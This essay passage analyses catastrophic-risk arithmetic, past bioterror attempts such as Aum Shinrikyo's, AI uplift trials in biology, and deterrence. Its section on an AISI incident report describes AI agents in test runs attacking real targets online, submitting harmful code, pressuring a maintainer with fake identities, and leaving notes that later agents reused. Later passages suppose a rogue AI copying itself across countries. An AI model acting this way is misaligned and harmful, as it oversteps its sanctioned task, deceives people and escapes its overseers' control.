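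Sotos used the same addition to argue that people worry too much about superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. If 3,000 people can already end civilization and an AI is as likely to do it as each of them, adding the AI shortens civilization's median survival time by only 28 days. An AI with a 5 percent chance per year would count as 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. But this calculation assumes that the AI doesn't change the risk from anyone else. Sotos was more concerned about specialized software that would increase the number of people with dangerous abilities.

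His results also depend on what counts as the end. In an earlier model by Cooper, from 2013, each of ten billion people had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that killed half the population on average. Extinction took 8,000 years on average, compared with Sotos's decades or centuries. But those odds imply about a thousand releases in the first year, so devastation by Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of humanity would come almost immediately.

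### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts can influence one another or fail for the same reason. An unknown obstacle might make a certain kind of attack impossible for everyone, for example because the weapon cannot do what its designers expect. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that such an obstacle exists, and that each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success if it doesn't. The average chance per attempt is then 1 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 43 percent, compared with 63 percent if the attempts were independent. More attempts cannot raise that chance above 50 percent.

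In this example, 100 failures raise the probability that the obstacle exists from 50 to 88 percent, and the next attempt has only about a 0.2 percent chance of success. A long record of failure should therefore lower our estimate of the risk from methods people have already tried. It is much weaker evidence about a new technology that may avoid the obstacle.

Sotos described his model as a best case for any given average value of P, arguing that letting P vary would make survival less likely. That is true when P differs between actors. If one of two actors has a 2 percent chance of ending civilization in a year and the other has none, civilization survives the year with a probability of 98 percent, slightly less than the 98.01 percent it would have if each had a 1 percent chance. But Sotos overlooked uncertainty about a condition that all actors share. This kind of uncertainty makes long-run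 survival more likely than the formula implies, because civilization is safe under some of the possible conditions.

Actors also learn from failure. If *p* starts at 1 percent and each failed attempt raises it by 0.1 percentage points, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is 53 percent, about double the 26 percent without learning. If defenders learn more than attackers, so that each failure makes the next attempt 5 percent less likely to succeed than the one before, the total chance never exceeds about 18 percent, however many attempts there are. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on which side learns faster. Attackers may have trouble learning from others who worked in secret or died in the attempt, while police forces and laboratories can share what they find.

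One attack can also inspire others. Bostrom argues that such an attack would make the option familiar everywhere, so more people would consider it. In the six-factor formula, a widely reported attempt might raise w even if it failed.

Defenses can also fail together. With d, c and m all at 50 percent, one technically sound attack in eight gets past all three defenses if they work independently. But a careful group that hides its preparations may also choose an attack that is hard to contain. Suppose half of the attacks come from such groups and each defense stops only 20 percent of them, while the other half are clumsy and each defense stops 80 percent. Each defense still stops 50 percent on average, so the averages in the formula are unchanged, but 26 percent of attacks now get past all three. This raises the chance of a catastrophe over 50 years from 46 to 73 percent.

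### Ten incidents in 122 test runs

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a small-scale example of risk adding up over many attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents worked on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to attack publicly used software by submitting harmful code and using fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

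Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent. At that rate, if runs were independent, the chance of at least one such incident would be 57 percent in ten runs and 99 percent in 50. Even if incidents were a hundred times rarer, at least one would be almost certain in 10,000 runs. A developer whose model behaves well in 99.9 percent of runs can still expect frequent incidents once many people use it.

However, the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The rate of incidents also varied by model, so the overall figure of 8 percent does not describe any of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 caused incidents in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one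 of its 35, and the other models in none of their 44.

The 8 percent figure shows, at most, how often agents attempted something forbidden under unusual conditions, not how often they would cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to solve the challenge rather than cause mass harm, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Estimating the risk of catastrophe would also require knowing how often such an attempt could cause one and how often defenders would fail to stop it. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behavior is in other settings, but warns that in several cases only human vigilance, rather than a reliable technical barrier, prevented a worse result.

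Researchers have begun to forecast rare behavior that a short test may miss. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the formula for at least one success to the questions users send to a model. If F is the share of questions whose risk of a harmful answer does not exceed some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* questions has a risk above it is 1 − Fⁿ. F is hard to estimate from a small sample because the dangerous questions are rare.

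*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tested the accuracy of such forecasts by using between 100 and 1,000 questions to predict the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000. For misuse, the better of two methods had an average logarithmic error of 1.67, which is a factor of about five if the logarithms are natural, or nearly 50 if they are base ten. The forecasts generally improved with more test questions. Forecasting human attackers is even harder, because nobody can run a thousand test attempts.

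### Risk that changes over time

If the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, however low, catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. At a constant 1 percent a year, civilization has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 500. Sotos used this compounding risk to explain why astronomers have found no other civilizations. After 80 times the median survival time, only about one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left, and that is roughly one for all the stars in the visible universe by his estimate.

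But the risk need not stay constant. If it starts at 1 percent a year and halves every ten years, the yearly risks add up to only about 15 percent, and civilization has an 86 percent chance of surviving them all. If it halves every 50 years, the chance is 48 percent. The risk also has to keep falling fast enough for survival to remain likely. If it is one in 100 this year, one in 101 next year, one in 102 the year after and so on, it falls forever, but the chance of survival still drops to one-half after 99 years and one-tenth after 891, and keeps falling toward zero.

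Sotos thought defenses might never permanently catch up with attacks. He argued that if biology allows a million different attacks and each takes a year to counter, the danger could last a million years. He also pointed out that after inventing a remedy, people have to produce and distribute it in time. However, he assumed that each attack needs a separate remedy, and some protections work against many pathogens.

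The yearly risk of a global catastrophe may well rise before it falls. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and significantly increase this risk for many years. It also argues that societies can reduce the risk by prioritizing protective technologies. The total risk then depends on how high the yearly risk rises and how long it stays high.

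*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) handles this by dividing the years from 2023 to 2100 into a safer period and a later "time of perils". The chance of avoiding catastrophe, defined as a pandemic that kills at least 10 percent of humanity, is

(1 − *c*q₀)^(years of the safer period) × (1 − *c*q₁ − *x*)^(years of peril)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the yearly chances of a serious but survivable pandemic in the two periods, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. *c* is the share of pandemics killing at least 1 percent of humanity that go on to kill 10 percent, and is unrelated to containment in the six-factor formula. A *c* of 0.16 best matched the forecasts of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), and 0.12 best matched those of experts in the field.

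The length of the dangerous period can matter as much as the yearly risk. If the total risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year for 20 years and then 1 percent a year for 57, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all 77 years is 55 percent. If defenders cannot lower the 1 percent risk but can end the dangerous period after 20 years, returning the risk to 0.1 percent a year for the remaining 37, the chance rises to 77 percent.

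## Why those who wanted mass casualties have mostly failed

Premise 4 requires actors who are willing and able to cause a catastrophe. A few terrorist groups have been willing, but none has yet been able. Some of the reasons they have failed may last, but AI may be able to remove others.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran the largest known biological weapons program of any non-state group. Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, drew on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

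Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first claimed that he and his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. The sect was willing to spend millions more on weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

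In 1990 the sect made an estimated 450 metric tons of liquid that was supposed to contain a deadly toxin. Members sprayed it from trucks near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Apparently nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. The sect had reason to expect this, because the liquid had not harmed the mice in its tests. One member had also fallen into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 Aum tried again with the bacterium that causes anthrax, and again seems to have harmed no people.

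Bleek thinks the most likely explanation in both cases is that Aum never obtained a dangerous strain. He also thinks the program would have failed even with one, because the sect would probably have had trouble growing it, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would have spread it too poorly to hurt many other people.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Presenting the study, Danzig explained that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates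 Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Analysts disagree about how reassuring this is. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people claim, because even a group as rich, dedicated and motivated as Aum failed at it. Bleek agrees that it is harder than popularly imagined, but he blames Aum's bungling as much as the inherent difficulty, and he notes that repeated failure did not discourage the sect. A more competent group could learn from Aum's mistakes. Danzig compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which most but not all chambers are empty.

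### Al-Qaeda, the Rajneeshees and the anthrax letters

Al-Qaeda was better organized than Aum and killed far more people, but it invested much less in biology. In the late 1990s Ayman al-Zawahiri, its second-in-command, started a small biological program in Afghanistan. He recruited a Pakistani scientist and later a Malaysian who had studied biology in the United States. The American-led invasion of late 2001 ended the work, and investigators found no sign that the program had produced a usable weapon.

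In 1984 the Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru who had settled in Oregon, contaminated salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The poisoning was a rehearsal for the leaders' plan to keep voters at home during a county election.

In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for many years at the US Army's biodefense laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one person with the right training and workplace killed people with anthrax, which Aum had failed to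 do with a large staff and millions of dollars. But the letters advised their recipients to take an antibiotic, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

None of the four cases therefore involved an attacker with both the will and the skill to kill on a vast scale. Aum wanted to but lacked the skill, and the sender of the letters, who had the skill, apparently did not want to kill that many people.

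### What stopped them

The most influential explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and from colleagues and cannot fully write down. An experienced biologist may recognize that a culture looks wrong without being able to explain how. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied past weapons programs to find out how much this knowledge mattered. She concludes in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that having experts isn't enough, and that success also depends on how a program organizes and manages its work and on the social environment in which people do it. She found the same constraints in small programs, such as South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's, as in large ones.

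Secrecy makes these problems worse because it keeps people from sharing knowledge. Aum decided not to order bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably fearing that investigators could trace the purchase, so it worked with material of doubtful quality. Its head of biology had trained with viruses and could hardly ask outside specialists for advice about bacteria. Many of the workers at its production sites probably didn't know what they were making, so they couldn't notice when something went wrong. Aum had also killed a member who tried to leave, and people in such a group may be reluctant to report bad news to the leader.

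Terrorists also tend to choose weapons that they expect to work. Al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people on September 11, 2001 with hijacked airliners, in a plot that the 9/11 Commission estimated cost $400,000 to $500,000. Asahara grew so frustrated with biological weapons that he decided American warnings about bioterrorism were a ruse to lure groups like his into a dead end. However, simpler weapons are an alternative only for attackers who would be satisfied with killing hundreds or thousands of people, because such weapons can't kill billions.

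The last explanation is that few people are both highly skilled and murderous. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as a reason why biological attacks are so rare. If one person in a million is willing to cause a catastrophe, which is Bostrom's figure, there are 8,000 such people worldwide. But if one person in 100,000 is able to cause one, and the two traits are independent, the expected number of people with both is only 0.08. The traits need not be independent, though. People with the patience to finish a doctorate may be less inclined than others to mass murder, which would lower the number. Aum raised it by recruiting educated people and then drawing them into violence step by step.

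### How much a short record proves

The formula for repeated attempts also works in reverse, from a record of failure to the chance of success. If *n* independent attempts have all failed, a common convention is to rule out any success rate *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of such a record, less than 5 percent. The highest value that survives is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call it the rule of three. It is poor when *n* is very small, as the table shows:

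| Failures without a success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | meaningless (150%) |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the 2001 anthrax letters. Neither caused a catastrophe, but two failures are too few to rule out statistically a success rate of 78 percent. Counting each of Aum's releases separately would add little evidence, since they probably failed for the same reason and so were not independent. To keep the total risk from 300 attempts under 10 percent, the success rate would have to be below one in 2,850. Showing statistically that it is that low would take more than 8,500 independent failures.

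Counting years instead of attempts gives a similar result. Fifty years without a catastrophic attack are compatible with a risk of up to 3/50, or 6 percent, per year. The record is also weak evidence about weapons that could start a pandemic, because the number of known terrorist attempts involving them is close to zero. Anthrax and botulinum, the toxin Aum tried to make, do not spread from person to person as influenza does, so even a complete success with either would have fallen far short of Bostrom's bio-doom.

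None of this makes a 78 percent success rate plausible. The reasons Aum failed are better evidence than the number of times it failed, and all the known reasons suggest that success was unlikely. The small number of attempts also suggests that very few groups have wanted such weapons enough to try.

The record should also make people wary of confident warnings. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that in 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No such attack with mass casualties took place. Adalja, an infectious disease physician, had often told audiences the same thing, that the science had become simpler and pathogens were widely available, though he added that developing weapons also takes a lot of tacit knowledge.

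### A laboratory test of AI help

If Aum failed because it lacked knowledge, an AI that supplies that knowledge could make premise 4 true. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the increase in a person's ability to complete a harmful task when they have AI. In early 2025, researchers had some reason to expect large uplift. An organizer of a later experiment recalled in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a novice with such a model could do the physical lab work.

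Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the best large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody taught them how to do it or told them which materials to choose.

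Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

The participants with AI did better on some finer measures. Sixty-nine percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further into the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

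The trial was less conclusive than its size suggests, because few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and experts and superforecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the observed success rates, the researchers had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. It concludes with some confidence that the effect was not large, but does not rule out a modest one.

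A modest effect could still matter, since gains at separate steps multiply. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would make the whole sequence about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The trial had a fair chance of detecting an effect of that size but found no sign of one. But completing the sequence would have left participants a long way from a weapon. Olvera notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the virus was simpler than influenza and that the trial did not cover deployment. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

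### Whether the obstacle was skill or bad advice

Many people took the result as support for the tacit-knowledge explanation. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one might expect if they needed to watch experienced people do the work. The results on individual tasks fit the explanation less well. The organizers had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder. Participants had to choose the right pieces and reagents, and the models often told them to use the wrong ones.

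Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. Their analysis, by the nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that the advice had become more accurate by 2026. If bad advice was the main obstacle, later models may already have removed much of it, but this prediction still needs to be tested with novices in a laboratory.

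Novices may also fail to make good use of the information a model can provide. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22 percent on average, novices with AI 28 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent. Having a novice involved seems to have roughly halved the score, although different teams ran these tests. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

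The other trials mostly measure planning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several of them. An OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a slight benefit from GPT-4, which could have been chance, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without AI. A 2026 study of biological tasks on a computer found a much larger effect, with AI-assisted novices 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models improved between the early studies and the later one, but the tasks also differed, and Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the estimates directly. They conclude that uplift exists but is mostly confined to digital work.

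There is still little laboratory evidence on how much AI helps novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten inexperienced participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. In a study by the developer Reflection, novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either its new model, Beam, or the existing model Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study as small and not statistically significant, with no laboratory work to check whether any plan would succeed. The study was designed to measure whether Beam adds to the risk from existing models, so it might show no difference even if both models helped a great deal. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

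In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that Bengio chaired, describes the same decisions. The companies meant that their tests could not exclude this risk, though people on both sides of the debate sometimes quote them as having found that the models do help.

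### Groups that already have some skill

Novices are the easiest people to test, but Aum's biologists were not novices. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighboring field, like Aum's virologist who was trying to grow bacteria, could use it to cover what they never learned. Organized groups can pool their skills and equipment to act on information that a lone person could not use. States and groups with similar resources would gain less relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement in their abilities could have larger consequences.

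AI could also help covert programs overcome some of the problems that secrecy causes. A member cannot call a specialist, but can privately question an open-weight model on their own computer. AI would help much less with bad management. Aum's own tests on mice had already shown that its toxin was useless, but the sect sprayed it over Tokyo anyway.

### The dispute between skeptics and the worried

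Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, thinks the number of people capable of causing a pandemic is about to grow enormously. Esvelt (2021) told Congress that no actor was known to have access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands were likely to gain it in the near future. He added that people could delay or prevent this spread. His *Delay, Detect, Defend* went further the next year, forecasting that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled individuals would be able to get the information they needed to cause a pandemic alone. The decade has not ended, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

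AI has since given him more cause for concern. In 2026 he was one of several biosecurity experts who told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed answers about how to carry out an attack (SFist, *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons*, 2026). David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, was especially disturbed that one chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask. The developers replied that the material was already public and did not enable anyone to do real-world harm. Other experts said an attack would still take considerable expertise.

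Olvera is skeptical about ability because an attack requires many steps that must all succeed. She argues that AI helps substantially with obtaining what the attack requires, but that the later steps are physical. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that technology removes the barrier even in principle. George Mason University (2024) summarizes her view that new tools, including AI, demand new expertise to solve the problems they create. This has often been true of laboratory equipment, but it is less obviously true of AI that can correctly explain how it should be used.

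In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, David Thorstad (2023) disputes his fellow philosopher Toby Ord's argument that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who might include someone with omnicidal motives grows thousands or millions of times larger. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at one in 30 over the next century, and Thorstad considers such figures exaggerated. Even if Thorstad is right about Ord's estimate, the single-rogue problem could still be serious, because an event that killed 15 percent of humanity would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

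Ord's argument about the pool holds only if the new members are about as likely to be willing as anyone else, and if access to the technology makes them able. In the earlier example, increasing the share of able people from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 would raise the expected number who are both willing and able from 0.08 to eight. But if "able" means able to order the materials and follow the first few steps, most of those eight would fail, as Aum did.

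Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will bring skill and motive together. Transformer quotes him as fearing that many people would like to kill on a huge scale, and that one of them eventually will if killing millions becomes easy. It also notes that the evidence for such warnings is limited, since no attack on that scale has happened.

There is even less evidence about motives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Esvelt said he believes that people who want to destroy all human life are more common than most of us suppose. If 30,000 people could start a pandemic, the expected number of attackers would be 0.03 if one in a million were willing, and three if one in 10,000 were. We can't tell from Aum's existence which rate is closer to the truth. The anthrax letters may be more troubling, because far fewer than a million people had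 the sender's skill and access, and one of them was apparently prepared to kill. The case shows that someone with scientific training and a security clearance can still intend harm, though being willing to kill a few people is very different from wanting to kill everyone.

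## Deterrence and attackers who do not fear retaliation

People who are willing and able to cause a catastrophe may still decide against it if they expect to fail or to suffer for it. Premise 5 is that neither prospect will stop them. A majority of defenders can punish almost anyone and protect many targets, but this deters only attackers who care about punishment or failure.

### When an attack seems worth attempting

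Suppose an actor believes that an attack would succeed with probability *p*. Let U stand for the value the actor places on each outcome. The actor attacks if

*p* · U(success) + (1 − *p*) · U(failure) > U(not attacking)

Defenders can change this calculation in three ways. Deterrence by punishment lowers U(failure) by threatening something the attacker values, and can also lower U(success) if retaliation follows a successful attack. Deterrence by denial lowers *p*. A better alternative to attacking, such as a political settlement, raises U(not attacking).

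If the actor prefers success to failure, an attack is worthwhile when *p* is higher than

*p*\* = [U(not attacking) − U(failure)] ÷ [U(success) − U(failure)]

The values in this table are invented:

| Actor | U(success) | U(failure) | U(not attacking) | Attacks if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with much to lose | 120 | 0 | 100 | 83% |
| Same state, facing certain retaliation | 10 | 0 | 100 | Never attacks |
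| Actor who expects to be destroyed anyway | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Same actor, threatened with something worse | 100 | −25 | 0 | 20% |
| Same actor, offered a better alternative | 100 | 0 | 20 | 20% |

The state is already doing well, so it would need to be very confident before risking everything for a modest gain. If its rival has second-strike capability, even a successful attack would bring ruin, so no value of *p* would justify attacking.

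An actor who expects to be destroyed anyway loses nothing by attempting an attack. Defenders who cut its chance of success from 10 percent to 0.1 percent make a catastrophe much less likely, but they don't give this actor a reason to hold back. Offering even a modest alternative to destruction can change the actor's decision, provided the actor believes the offer.

### Where threats of punishment fail

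In the years after September 11, 2001, many scholars and the George W. Bush administration doubted that deterrence could work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, trace these doubts to three beliefs: that terrorists are irrational, that they are willing to die, and that retaliation is impossible because nobody can find them.

Someone who plans to die in an attack has little reason to fear execution or prison. Apocalyptic beliefs can even make punishment attractive. A war of retaliation would further the goal of someone who wants to bring about the end of the world, as Aum Shinrikyo's leader eventually did. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that groups with ordinary political aims may also want to provoke retaliation, because civilian deaths can win them new supporters.

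Defenders also have to know whom to punish. Seven years after the anthrax letters of 2001, prosecutors had not charged anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would encourage attackers who expect to stay anonymous. This difficulty could also lead a government to blame the wrong country and start a war.

Even when defenders know who is responsible, they may find nothing to strike. A government has territory and armed forces, but a lone attacker may have only a rented room. An AI that has copied itself onto computers in many countries could lose one copy with little harm to its plans.

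An attacker who fears punishment may still not expect it. If someone counts a penalty as a loss of 100 but sees only a 5 percent chance of being caught, the expected loss is 5. Better forensic work could raise the expected loss, but only for attackers who know about it and still have something to lose.

### What committed groups still have to lose

Trager and Zagorcheva reply that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose methods that advance them. When it was useful, some have worked with groups and states whose beliefs they opposed. Deterrence requires only that what a group expects to gain and lose influences its decisions enough, not that the group is perfectly rational.

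A group willing to sacrifice its members may be much less willing to sacrifice its cause. Many groups care most about a local conflict, and a powerful state can threaten to help their opponents in it. The state doesn't have to find the group's members, since it can give money and weapons to the government they are fighting. But it also has to offer to hold back if the group complies. Trager and Zagorcheva recommended this approach toward the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines. Under their proposal, the United States and the Philippine government would accommodate some of the group's political goals for as long as it refused to cooperate with al-Qaeda.

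They also cite the conflict between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. In 1996 an Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes but did not stop Hezbollah's rockets. The two sides then agreed that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel and its Lebanese allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote that the agreement had generally held, but Israel and Hezbollah went to war in July 2006, a few months after their article appeared. A decade of partial restraint can save many lives in such a conflict, but deterrence against an irreversible attack must never fail.

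Many of the people who help a terrorist group are easier to deter than its leaders. Large attacks need financiers and suppliers, some of whom have comfortable lives to lose. States that sponsor terrorism have even more to lose, and Trager and Zagorcheva expect powerful states to retaliate in proportion to the damage. A government might therefore risk supporting small attacks but not a very large one.

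They recommend threatening punishment for the early stages of a plot. The planning for September 11 began in Hamburg as early as 1996, and for years nobody involved could have been sure that it would work. Suppose a financier values a successful attack at 100 and counts punishment as a loss of 50. When the plot has a 4 percent chance of success, an 8 percent risk of punishment cancels the expected gain. If the financier decides when the chance of success is 80 percent, even certain punishment does not cancel it.

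Trager and Zagorcheva point out that deterring individuals weakens a group only if the group has trouble replacing them. A skilled biologist is probably harder to replace than a gunman, so the threat of punishment may be more useful against biological plots than against bombings. Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario requires a team of five semi-skilled people. If each independently has an even chance of being frightened off, only about 3 percent of such teams remain complete. The leader can look for replacements, but anyone approached might go to the police.

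AI could weaken this protection even if no attacker became more ruthless. If it did the work of four of the five team members, only the fifth would be left to deter, and that person might be the fanatic who started the plot. The laboratory trials so far do not show that AI can replace skilled helpers in this way.

Trager and Zagorcheva accept that some terrorists cannot be deterred because they will run any risk and their aims are exactly opposed to those of the state they attack, leaving no outcome that both sides would prefer to fighting. They thought that, from the American point of view, only parts of al-Qaeda's network fit this description. A person who wants to kill everyone would also fit it, because they have no political cause that would outlast their success and that defenders could threaten.

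Such a group may also pause its attacks to prepare a larger one. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that governments could mistake the pause for successful deterrence. Defenders can still benefit if they use the pause to find the group, but otherwise they may face a more capable attacker when it ends.

### Making failure more likely

Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work against every type of terrorist group, including those that do not fear punishment. Governments can strengthen embassies and cockpit doors, for example, and show that they will not make concessions after an attack. Both measures reduce what a group can expect to achieve.

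Critics of this approach often point out that attackers move to easier targets. In 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, partly because American facilities in the Middle East and elsewhere were better protected. Trager and Zagorcheva argue instead that the stronger defenses had kept al-Qaeda away from targets it valued more, and that easier access to those targets would probably have encouraged more attacks.

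The benefit of diverting an attacker depends on what the attacker does instead. Suppose a group values a pandemic at 100 and a successful bombing at 10, and expects the bombing to work half the time. If it loses nothing by failing, it will prefer the bombing once it thinks the pandemic has less than a 5 percent chance of success. A bombing can kill hundreds of people, but it would still be far less harmful than a pandemic. If the group switches to another pathogen, the defenders may have gained nothing. Someone who wants only human extinction would have no reason to switch to a bombing.

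Denial deters people only if they recognize that they are likely to fail. Aum kept trying after repeated failures, and a more dangerous group might succeed before giving up. Defenders therefore have reason to publicize that protection exists, though explaining how it works could help an attacker get around it.

Hardening and other defenses help even against people they fail to deter. In the six-factor formula, these people still count toward *w*, the share of actors who try, but good defenses stop more of their attempts.

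### Weapons that endanger their users

Bengio used the risk of infecting one's own side to explain why biological warfare is rare. This risk can deter an attacker even if nobody finds out who was responsible. It lowers U(success), because the more widely a contagious disease spreads, the more likely it is to reach the attacker's own people.

Suppose the state in the table values a successful biological attack at 120 and doing nothing at 100, but the disease might spread back to it and reduce the value of the attack to zero. If the chance of this is *b*, a successful attack is worth 120 × (1 − *b*) on average. The state should therefore not attack if *b* is more than one-sixth, even if it is certain that the weapon would work.

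The danger to the user deters attackers most from using the biological agents best able to kill people around the world. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so an attacker can use it without starting an epidemic at home, but for the same reason it cannot cause a pandemic.

A political movement would normally want its supporters to survive. A sect that expected to inherit the world after an apocalypse, as Aum did at one stage, might also hesitate, unless its members believed that God or a vaccine would protect them. People who want everyone to die, including themselves, would have no such reason to hesitate.

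A rogue AI would not fear infection, as Bengio pointed out, but it might still need people to run the power plants and factories that keep it working. If so, a pandemic would endanger the AI too, at least until machines could do that work. An AI that wanted to rule people or bargain with them would also have a reason to keep them alive.

### The threat of sabotage between states

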